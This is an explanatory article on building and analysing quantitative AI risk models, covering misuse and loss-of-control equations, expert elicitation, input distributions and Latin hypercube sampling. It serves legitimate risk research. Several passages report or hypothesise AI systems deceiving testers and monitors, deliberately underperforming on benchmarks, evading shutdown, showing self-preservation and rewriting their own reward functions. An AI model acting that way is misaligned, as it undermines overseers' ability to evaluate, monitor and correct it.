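# Sensitivity analysis of AI risk models: what decides whether an event happens and what decides how large it is

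## What does an AI risk model calculate?

An AI risk model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about attackers, safeguards and AI systems into an estimate of how often some harm will occur and how large it will be. An analyst might use one to estimate what ransomware will cost next year if criminals have a capable coding model, or how likely people are to lose control of an AI system before 2040. The quantities the analyst must supply, such as the number of criminal groups or the chance that a safeguard fails, are the inputs, and the resulting estimate is the output. Most of the inputs are guesses, because few people have measured them. Sensitivity analysis is a family of methods for finding which guesses affect the output most.

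Engineers built models of this kind long before anybody applied them to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, assigned each a probability and combined the probabilities. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act now calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to model risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on what they are.

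Developers mostly publish capability scores, such as how many hacking exercises an AI model solves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which has to be in units of harm and likelihood.

### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

The usual starting point is the definition in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), in which a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. The risk is the whole list of triplets. Sorting the list by damage and adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario, gives a "risk curve", which shows the probability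 of damage of at least any chosen size.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than the common "probability times consequence", because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. This is reasonable for a type of reactor that has run for decades. AI systems have a short record and change from year to year, so an uneventful past is weaker evidence for them.

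Two of the three questions define the terms that matter most for ranking inputs. Occurrence is whether the harmful event happens, expressed as a probability or a frequency per year. Severity is the size of the harm given that the event has happened, in deaths, money or another stated unit. That condition is easy to overlook. An analyst who averages harm over all possible futures, including those without the event, will wrongly conclude that a lock that only prevents burglaries also reduces the average loss per burglary.

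### The form of a misuse model

In a misuse model a person uses AI to do harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from four factors:

harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × harm per success

Cybersecurity analysts will recognise this approach from an older framework, Factor Analysis of Information Risk. Jackson and colleagues describe how it splits cyber risk into the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the magnitude of the loss.

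As an invented example, suppose fifty criminal groups each attempt four ransomware attacks a year, or 200 in total. An attempt succeeds only if the group gets into the victim's network (probability 0.5), then spreads through it undetected (0.2), then extracts a payment (0.5). The product of these probabilities is 0.05, so the model predicts ten successful attacks a year. If each costs $1 million, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Expected loss is the frequency of events multiplied by their average severity, for one fixed set of inputs. It is measured in money per unit of time, such as euros per year in *Definition of Risk*, an engineering textbook chapter from TU Delft.

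Each stage probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chain this way and also allow for alternatives within a stage. For example, a group that can enter either by phishing or through a software vulnerability stays out only if both routes fail. If the routes have success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the group gets in with probability 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. They acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between stages. This probably matters, because a group skilled enough to get in is likely to be skilled enough to stay hidden, and a model that uses the average group's chances at every stage would then underestimate the chance of success.

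The analyst calculates the harm with and without AI. The difference, called the uplift, is what AI contributes. Suppose AI doubles the attempts per group and raises the chance of spreading without detection from 0.2 to 0.3. The model then gives 400 attempts, a success probability of 0.075 and 30 successful attacks, so the uplift is 20 attacks, or $20 million a year.

AI could also raise the harm per success, but the analyst's choice of model structure can determine in advance whether the results show this. In their central cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues let AI increase the volume of attacks and, for some types of attack, the chance of success, but they hold harm per success fixed. No equation connects AI capability to severity, so a sensitivity analysis of those calculations could not find that one affects the other. Murray and colleagues, by contrast, have experts estimate the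 effect of AI on harm as well, for example on the size of a ransom.

### The form of a loss-of-control model

The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes loss of control as an AI model exceeding its authorised limits to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the outcome. Loss of control involves no attackers to count, so risk models usually follow a series of safeguard failures instead.

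The model's structure comes from two old engineering diagrams. A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an event tree works forwards from an event through the responses that might succeed or fail. Joining them at the event makes a "bow-tie". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that some developer trains a power-seeking system by 2040. Testing before release misses it with probability 0.5, monitoring misses it with probability 0.4, and the shutdown mechanism fails with probability 0.5. The probability of losing control by this route is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%. The analyst calculates the probability of each other route in the same way and adds them all up, which is roughly right as long as each is small. If control is lost, emergency isolation fails with probability 0.5 and backup infrastructure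 with probability 0.4, so the worst consequence follows in 20% of those cases. The inputs before the event affect whether it happens, measured here as a probability by a certain date, while the inputs after it affect how severe it is.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the failures before it. A system that can deceive its testers may well deceive its monitors. If testing and monitoring each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when whatever defeats the testing also defeats the monitoring.

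*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises event trees and bow-ties for assuming a clearly identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. If people hand decisions to AI systems little by little, the event has no date, and the analyst has to choose a threshold for what counts as an occurrence. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control also differs from misuse in having no baseline. An analyst of AI-enabled extortion can start from the rate of extortion before criminals had AI, but there is no past rate of losing control of AI systems that did not yet exist.

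### A random number of events, each of random size

Expected loss is the cost of an average year, and actual years differ from it. Insurers describe the variation with a compound loss process. The number of events in a period is random, each event then draws its own random size, and the total loss is the sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, events arrive independently at a constant average rate of λ per year (a Poisson process), and the losses are independent draws from one distribution with mean ξ and variance σ². The expected annual loss is λ × ξ, and its variance is λ × (σ² + ξ²). Because ξ is squared in the variance, the annual loss varies much more with a few large events than with many small ones that have the same expected total.

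*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies this process to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. When there are past events to count, the estimated frequency is the number of events divided by the years of observation, and the estimated mean severity is the total loss divided by the number of events. If no catastrophe has happened, the estimated frequency is zero and the mean severity is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

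They propose to address this by having one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate community of insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each story and the loss it would cause. The precedent is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which had insurers estimate their losses from a kind of attack that has never happened anywhere, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

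Carpenter and colleagues sort events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. Their estimate multiplies the frequency of each observed or imagined event, λ, by its severity, ξ, and adds up the results. An analyst who relies on history alone, and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk, underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is a quarter and an imagined event would happen once in 100 years and cost $1 billion, the analyst misses $7.5 million of the $10 million expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this error to the frequency of catastrophes, not necessarily to their severity. The choice of scenarios is therefore an assumption about which events can happen, and ranking the inputs will not reveal it, because a ranking covers only what is in the model.

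*Dark Speculation* presents a framework and does not estimate actual AI losses. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters who price an imaginary disaster never learn whether they were right. Their correction for this assumes that the errors average out to zero, so further rounds will not help if the underwriters all err in the same direction. The framework also deliberately excludes slow, continuous harm, so it is of little use for studying gradual loss of control.

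### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose that the long-run rate of successful ransomware attacks is exactly ten a year. One year might still bring six and another fourteen. This chance variation, which remains even when the analyst knows every input, is called aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about an input, and better evidence could reduce it. For example, the analyst does not know the true number of criminal groups, but good police intelligence would narrow it down.

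Kaplan and Garrick already made this distinction, using "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge. The chance of heads on the next toss of a coin can be given as a single number, but a prediction of the share of heads in 10,000 future tosses needs a curve, because the coin may be biased and nobody is sure by how much. They treated risk in the same way. Since the analyst does not know the true frequencies, a full statement of the risk is a family of risk curves, each with a level of confidence.

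According to Touzet and colleagues, uncertainty about advanced AI is largely epistemic because historical data is lacking, outside researchers have restricted access, and developers train these systems rather than design their inner workings part by part. The intervals that experts give for inputs also express epistemic uncertainty. When an expert in the procedure of Murray and colleagues gives a range of 5 to 20 attacks a year, she is unsure of the average, not predicting that the yearly count will vary between 5 and 20.

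Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to carry these ranges through the model. They run the model thousands of times, each time drawing a random value for every input and producing one output. The outputs together form a distribution, which analysts can use to estimate, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the methodology of Murray and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates in nine cyber models.

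An analyst can separate the two kinds of uncertainty by nesting one simulation inside another. The outer loop draws values for the unknown inputs, such as the number of groups, and the inner loop simulates many years with those values held fixed. Variation within an inner loop comes from chance, while differences between inner loops come from not knowing the inputs, and only those differences would shrink with better evidence.

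### Why one ranking is not enough

Uncertainty analysis measures how wide the distribution of outputs is, and sensitivity analysis finds which inputs make it wide. For both, the analyst must first choose an output, and expected loss is the obvious candidate. It can be added across scenarios, and Anterola and colleagues base their proposed misuse thresholds on it because it expresses several companies' differing rules in one unit. Its weakness is clear when the ransomware example is compared with an attack on an electricity grid that happens once in 100 years and costs $1 billion.

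| | Ransomware | Grid attack |
|---|---|---|
| Events per year | 10 | 0.01 |
| Cost of each event | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no event | about 1 in 22,000 | about 99% |
| Standard deviation of annual loss | about $3.2 million | $100 million |

The last two rows assume Poisson arrivals and a fixed cost per event. A government could pay for the ransomware attacks out of an annual budget, but the grid attack will most likely cost it nothing for decades and then a hundred times the annual average at once. The law can also treat the two differently. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, sets the threshold for catastrophic damage at more than $1 billion, and Anterola and colleagues note that it counts property damage from a single incident, not the total for a year. One grid attack would be right at that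 threshold, although a thousand separate ransomware attacks at $1 million each would all be far below it.

Kaplan and Garrick accepted that an analyst can reduce a risk curve to one number, but warned of a "great loss of information". A ranking of inputs loses information in the same way. Suppose the analyst in the ransomware case knows the number of groups to within a factor of 5 (20 to 100), the chance of success to within a factor of 10 (0.02 to 0.2) and the cost per attack to within a factor of 100 ($100,000 to $10 million). Expected loss is the product of these three inputs and the fixed number of attempts, so the input with the widest range has the most effect. Cost therefore ranks first, followed by the chance of success and then the number of groups.

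If the output is the number of successful attacks, the chance of success ranks first and cost has no effect, since it plays no part in whether an attack succeeds. Only cost matters, of the three inputs, if the output is severity. A police force that wanted fewer attacks but had only the ranking for expected loss would start by researching the wrong input, the size of ransoms.

Inputs separate cleanly when each affects only occurrence or only severity, but AI capability often affects both. For example, a better coding model may lead to more successful attacks and larger ransoms. AI capability can then rank high in the sensitivity analysis for one output and low for the other.

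## Where do the inputs come from when little has been measured?

An analyst must give each input a range of plausible values before ranking the inputs. Reliability engineers can often get these ranges by counting past failures, but people who model AI risk mostly have to ask experts. The width of the experts' ranges then affects the ranking, whether or not the experts had good reasons for choosing that width.

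### From a benchmark score to an input

Murray and colleagues start with a baseline, the value of each input if attackers got no useful help from AI. They take it from past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert in the field reviews every value. To test the review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one cyber model, along with the written reasons for them, before sending them to the reviewer. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and invented values may be easier to spot than honest mistakes.

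The next step is to choose key risk indicators, measurements of an AI system that can stand in for missing data about the real world. These could include uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, or incident reports. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) because they are cheap and anyone can run them again on a new AI model. Their cyber models rely on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Some of the inputs are only loosely related to what these benchmarks measure. For example, neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the experts had to infer how well an AI model would deceive an employee from how well it solves technical problems.

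The experts then answer a conditional question. For example, if this is the hardest coding task that an AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten, how likely is a criminal group with full access to the model to develop a certain kind of malware? They answer it for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and each task gives one point on a curve from benchmark score to input value. When a developer releases a new model, the analyst can use its benchmark score to read the input value off the curve, without consulting the experts again.

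The group follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert makes estimates alone, the group discusses them, each expert revises their own, and the analyst combines the revised estimates. An estimate consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. Experts choose their own confidence level because earlier research suggests that this reduces overconfidence.

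The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten inputs, so each expert had to give 50 estimates across five tasks, with reasons, and then revise them in a second round. To save effort, the analysts did not ask about the effect of AI on any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. AI cannot raise such a high probability by much, so leaving out its effect changes the risk estimate little, but a sensitivity analysis will show no effect of AI at that step.

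Finally, the analyst fits a probability distribution to each expert's figures and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws all the inputs from that expert's distributions. An expert who thinks AI will be very useful to criminals at one stage of an attack probably thinks the same about the other stages, and sampling this way preserves that correlation. If a run mixed experts, high and low opinions would partly cancel out and the range of results would be too narrow.

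The procedure assumes that the benchmark scores are right, but testers might fail to get the best performance out of an AI model, or the model might deliberately underperform. Murray and colleagues expect that if analysts included the probability of this as an input, it would outweigh every other input, because scores that are too low would make analysts underestimate the risk in all their risk models at once.

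### Human and simulated experts

For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the analysts approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed. These experts covered only one of the paper's nine attack scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. The full set of scenarios required thousands of estimates, so the analysts prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds.

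On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because a risk model multiplies its inputs. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of its correct value. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk due to AI was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

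This does not prove that the simulated experts were wrong, since nobody knows the true values and some of the human answers were also odd. One expert, asked about the effect of AI, gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. The analysts also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, as they should if they recognise they might be wrong. The correlation between disagreement and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some hardly took the disagreement into account.

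For sensitivity analysis, the width of the estimates matters as much as their centre. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human estimates of total risk had a longer tail of very bad outcomes at higher levels of AI capability, which makes sense because nobody has observed such systems yet. The simulated estimates showed no clear pattern, and sometimes even implied less uplift for a harder task, although an AI model that can solve the harder task is assumed to be able to solve the easier ones too. An analyst who relies on simulated experts may therefore give the number of attackers and the damage per attack ranges that are too narrow, and the analysis would then rank both too low.

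### What a measured input looks like

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices to test whether language models helped them with biology tasks in a physical laboratory. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues registered their statistical plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and had the results judged independently.

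The researchers estimated that AI made the novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the result is compatible with AI somewhat reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a pre-registered result would be.

The interval spans a factor of about 3.5. This is narrower than a guess that spans a factor of 10 or 100, but it is still wide, and it covers only one input. The trial measured the chance of success at laboratory tasks, which affects whether an attack happens. It did not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. It also tested language models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

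Hong and colleagues point out that the best language models already outperformed experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. The benefit to novices was nonetheless modest and uncertain, which is a reason to be cautious about using benchmark scores to estimate real-world success. But nobody can run a trial of this size for every new AI model, which is one reason Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks.

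### Surveys and reviews of evidence

Other sources cover many risks at once, in less detail. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), carried out with the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the years 2025 to 2030. On average, they gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no additional measures. Even with what the survey called pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

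These figures are hard to use as inputs. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, but a risk model has to express severity in one unit. The risks also overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. It seems more likely that the experts counted the same catastrophes under several headings, such as "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", than that they are that pessimistic.

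The format of the answers at least lets an analyst separate occurrence from severity. For example, an imaginary expert might assign 40% to negligible harm, 48% to the three middle levels and 12% to catastrophe. If anything above negligible counts as an event, the probability of occurrence is 60%, and the chance that an event is catastrophic is 12/60, or 20%. A stricter definition of an event would lower the probability of occurrence and raise the average severity of the outcomes that still count.

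An analyst modelling loss of control might take inputs from experiments on AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered all aspects of the property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

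Uuk and colleagues rated six properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and self-preservation, which means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws. They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies of it disagreed. They rated situational awareness, an AI system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". None of the studies scored well on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to meet that standard responsibly for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape might let it escape.

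Uuk and colleagues stress that the labels are not probabilities, so an analyst should not translate "weakly plausible" into, say, 10%. Some of the experiments produced rates, but these can't be used directly as inputs either. For example, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that language models rewrote their own reward functions less than 1% of the time after training on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. We can infer little from that rate about AI systems with ordinary training. The labels also depend on the raters. According to Uuk and colleagues, stricter or more generous raters could put situational awareness anywhere from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible". The studies tested AI systems available up to mid-2025, so the results may not apply to later ones. For a risk model, the review mainly supports giving very wide ranges to inputs such as the chance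 of deception.

### Choosing a distribution

An analyst who has a lowest and a highest value must still decide how the probability is spread between them. Imagine an expert who thinks that there are between 10 and 1,000 criminal groups, with a best guess of 100. Five common distributions turn this into quite different inputs:

| Distribution | Shape | Chance of fewer than 100 groups | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
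| Uniform | Every value is equally likely | 9% | 505 |
| Triangular | Rises in a straight line to the best guess, then falls in a straight line | 9% | 370 |
| PERT (a Beta distribution stretched to fit the range) | A smooth hump with more weight near the best guess | 22% | 235 |
| Log-uniform | Every factor of ten is equally likely | 50% | 215 |
| Lognormal | A bell curve on a logarithmic scale | 50% | 266 |

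The lognormal row is based on a 90% chance that the number lies between 10 and 1,000, while in the other rows these values are absolute limits.

The uniform distribution puts 91% of the probability above the expert's best guess, even though it looks neutral. So does the triangular distribution with its peak at 100, because the stretch from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the stretch from 10 to 100. On a logarithmic scale the two stretches are the same length, so a log-uniform or lognormal distribution is a much better way to express uncertainty about a number's order of magnitude. The interval from Hong and colleagues is also roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, since 1.4 is about 1.9 times the lower limit and the upper limit is about 1.9 times 1.4.

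A Beta distribution suits most probabilities because it stays between 0 and 1. Murray and colleagues use it for the chance of success at each step. For quantities, they use a PERT distribution, whose mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the limits and m is the best guess. They note that a lognormal distribution is an alternative for costs, but they kept to one family for simplicity. A very small probability that might be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 also needs a logarithmic scale.

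A firm upper limit is most dangerous for severity, because it rules out any disaster larger than the experts imagined. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar process, such as older warehouse robots, and updating it as data on AI arrive. To allow for rare disasters, Perrier draws most outcomes from this ordinary distribution and a small fraction, ε, from a heavy-tailed one, in which extreme values are much more common. If ε is 1%, the average ordinary loss is $1 million and the average extreme loss is $200 million, the average across all events is about $3 million, and two-thirds of that comes from the 1% of events drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution. Nobody has much data on ε for AI systems, so the average severity could depend mostly on a guess.

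### How the ranges affect the ranking

The effect of the ranges is easiest to see when harm is the product of two independent inputs, A and B. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(harm) = log A + log B

The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two logarithms, A's share of the variance in log(harm) is:

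s_A² / (s_A² + s_B²)

When the two inputs have equal spreads, each accounts for 50% of the log-variance. If the analyst decides that A is more uncertain and doubles its spread, A's share rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, even though nothing about attackers or AI systems has changed.

In the earlier ransomware example, the range for the number of groups spans a factor of 5, the chance of success a factor of 10 and the cost per attack a factor of 100. If all three have log-uniform distributions, the number of groups accounts for 9% of the log-variance in expected loss, the chance of success for 18% and the cost per attack for 73%. If good data on ransoms narrowed the cost range to a factor of 10, its share would fall to 40%, the same as the share for the chance of success.

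When the input ranges reflect what people do not know, the sensitivity ranking points to the research that would reduce the uncertainty most. The ranking can be misleading when a range's width has some other cause. For example, an expert may be 60% sure that a lognormal input lies within a range, while the analyst treats the range as if the expert were 90% sure. The input's spread is then about half of what it should be, and in the product of two equally uncertain inputs, its share of the uncertainty drops from 50% to about 21%. Overconfidence has the same effect. An analyst can check for this by widening the suspect ranges and seeing whether the order of the inputs changes.

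An input with a small share of the variance can still be important. If everyone knew there were exactly 50 criminal groups, the number of groups would account for none of the variance, but a police force that broke up half of them might still halve the number of attacks.

### Inputs that vary together

The formula for the shares holds only if the inputs are independent. Attackers' skill links the stages of an attack, and it probably also links their chance of success to the ransoms they obtain. If the logarithms of two inputs have correlation ρ, the log-variance of their product is s_A² + s_B² + 2ρs_As_B. With equal spreads and a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.8 times the variance under independence. There is also no single correct way to divide this variance between the inputs, because part of it belongs to both.

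When inputs share a common cause, such as the attackers' skill, the best solution is to add that cause to the model as its own input. Murray and colleagues recommend this where the cause is known. They admit that their cyber models leave out at least one link between inputs, since more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed.

Where the cause is unknown, an analyst can use a copula, a function that describes how inputs vary together, separately from the distribution of each one. According to Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution of two inputs has the form:

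F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions of the individual inputs, and C is the copula. A simulation draws a pair of related percentiles, such as the 90th and the 84th. It looks up the 90th percentile of the chance of success and the 84th percentile of the ransom, so both inputs keep the distributions that the experts gave them.

Perrier lists several families of copulas, which differ most at the extremes. With a Gaussian copula, the most extreme values of two inputs rarely occur together, even if the inputs are strongly correlated, while with a Gumbel copula very high values often do. The choice of copula can greatly change the estimated probability of a disaster, and there is seldom enough data to show which one is right.

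An analyst who cannot justify any copula can still calculate limits on the joint probability. Suppose an attack has two stages, which succeed with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. If they are independent, both succeed with probability 0.42. If the dependence is unknown, the answer could be as low as 0.3, because the two probabilities add up to 1.3 and so must overlap by at least 0.3. It could be as high as 0.6 if every attacker who completes the second stage also completes the first.

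*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends this idea to whole models, including those with uncertain distributions. The analyst gives each uncertain input a "probability box", two curves that its true cumulative distribution must lie between. The analyst then cuts each of these inputs into slices and finds the lowest and highest output for every combination of slices. A computer searches for ways to spread probability over the combinations that make the results as low or as high as possible, while keeping the probability of each input's slices fixed. In Iskandar's illustrative model, ignoring or simplifying the dependence between inputs made the range of plausible outcomes look narrower.

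These limits are safer than arbitrarily assuming independence, but they take a lot of computation. Ten inputs with ten slices each make ten billion combinations, and the resulting limits may be too wide to be useful. Iskandar's method also works when only some inputs have probability boxes and the computer draws the others at random from ordinary distributions. For a large AI risk model, it is probably more practical to use the boxes only for a few inputs whose dependence matters most, such as the effects of AI on the chance of success and on the damage per attack.

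## How does Latin hypercube sampling cover the range of inputs?

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst must choose which combinations of values to run through the model. There are too many to try them all, since even three values for each of 20 inputs make about 3.5 billion combinations. Simple random sampling, the most basic form of Monte Carlo simulation, picks each run independently of the others, so one part of an input's range may get several runs and another part none. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this uneven coverage for each input.

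*Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty* (Helton and Davis, 2002) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study. Reviewers praised the study but criticised how it represented the uncertainty in its results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its contractors then looked for better ways to carry uncertainty through complex models, and the statistician W. J. Conover came up with Latin hypercube sampling.

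### The algorithm

McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of their 1979 paper, give the procedure for N runs:

1. Divide the distribution of each input into N slices of equal probability.
2. Draw one value at random from each slice.
3. Shuffle the N values of each input, independently of the other inputs.
4. Put the first value of every input into run 1, the second value of every input into run 2, and so on.

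A computer usually works with percentiles first and converts them into values afterwards. In the notation of Aistleitner, Hofer and Tichy, slightly adapted, the percentile of input j in run i is:

u_ij = (π_j(i) − 1 + r_ij) / N

Here π_j is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to N, so π_j(i) is the slice that input j gets in run i. The random number r_ij, between 0 and 1, sets the position within that slice. To get the value of the input, Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, apply the inverse of its cumulative distribution function F_j:

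x_ij = F_j⁻¹(u_ij)

Suppose a model has two inputs and the analyst can run it only five times. The chance that an attack succeeds is log-uniform between 0.001 and 0.1, and the number of attempts per year is uniform between 100 and 1,100. The model multiplies them to get the number of successful attacks per year.

For the chance of success, F⁻¹(u) = 0.001 × 100^u. The middle of the first slice is the 10th percentile, so its value is 0.001 × 100^0.1, or 0.0016. The midpoints of the other four slices are 0.0040, 0.010, 0.025 and 0.063. For attempts, the midpoints are 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000. The table compares an invented Latin hypercube sample with five invented simple random draws. The Latin hypercube sample uses the midpoints to make the slices easy to see, but an analyst would normally draw at random within each slice.

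| Run | Latin hypercube: chance of success | Attempts | Successful attacks | Simple random: chance of success | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0016 | 800 | 1.3 | 0.017 | 550 | 9.4 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 200 | 0.8 | 0.0014 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 600 | 6.0 | 0.026 | 620 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 1,000 | 25.0 | 0.0050 | 230 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 400 | 25.2 | 0.021 | 680 | 14.3 |
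| Average | | | 11.7 | | | 8.5 |

The exact average is 12.9. Three of the random draws for the chance of success landed in the fourth slice and none in the top slice, which runs from 0.04 to 0.1. The top slice contributes 61% of the average chance of success, so missing it makes the estimate too low. Five independent draws miss the top slice 33% of the time and cover all five slices less than 4% of the time.

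A Latin hypercube sample gives the analyst a table of inputs and outputs. The analyst then needs a separate statistic, such as a partial rank correlation coefficient or a Sobol index, to rank the inputs. For example, *Stability and robustness of a generalized pump-leak model* (Tarrant, Kay and Aminzare, 2026) combined Latin hypercube sampling with Sobol indices to find which quantities matter most in a model of how cells regulate their volume.

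### How much accuracy it adds

Two samples of five prove little, but there is a general result about the gain in accuracy. Any model's output can be written as a sum:

output = average + effect of each input alone + interactions

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the example, 100 extra attempts produce 0.1 extra successful attacks if the chance of success is 0.001, and 10 if it is 0.1. A model without interactions is additive.

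With simple random sampling, the estimated average of an output Y has a variance of Var(Y)/N. Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, showed that a Latin hypercube sample with independent inputs and a large N reduces this to approximately:

(Var(Y) − V₁ − V₂ − … − V_K) / N

V_j is the variance due to input j alone, and K is the number of inputs. The V terms drop out because every sample covers the whole range of each input evenly, so the average effect of each input alone hardly changes from one sample to the next. The values of different inputs are still paired at random, so the variance from interactions remains.

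In the two-input example, the separate effects of each input make up 84% of the variance. Latin hypercube sampling removes that part, so it estimates the average about as precisely as simple random sampling with six times as many runs. In the earlier ransomware example, whose three uncertain inputs span factors of 5, 10 and 100, the share is 66%, and simple random sampling would need about three times as many runs. But if a model multiplied ten log-uniform inputs that each spanned a factor of 100, the share would be less than 0.3%, and Latin hypercube sampling would hardly help to estimate the average.

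If a model multiplies its inputs to calculate harm, the logarithm of the harm is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. A Latin hypercube sample can estimate the average of such a sum very well. The same sample can give a poor estimate of the average harm, which depends on rare runs where many inputs are high at once.

Stein's formula applies to large samples. McKay and colleagues proved that, for a sample of any size, the variance is no higher than with simple random sampling if the output is monotonic, that is, if raising a given input always moves the output in the same direction or leaves it unchanged. Many AI risk models meet this condition, since more attackers or weaker safeguards should never reduce the harm. According to Drew and Homem-de-Mello, Hoshino and Takemura later extended the proof to models in which one input does not meet the condition.

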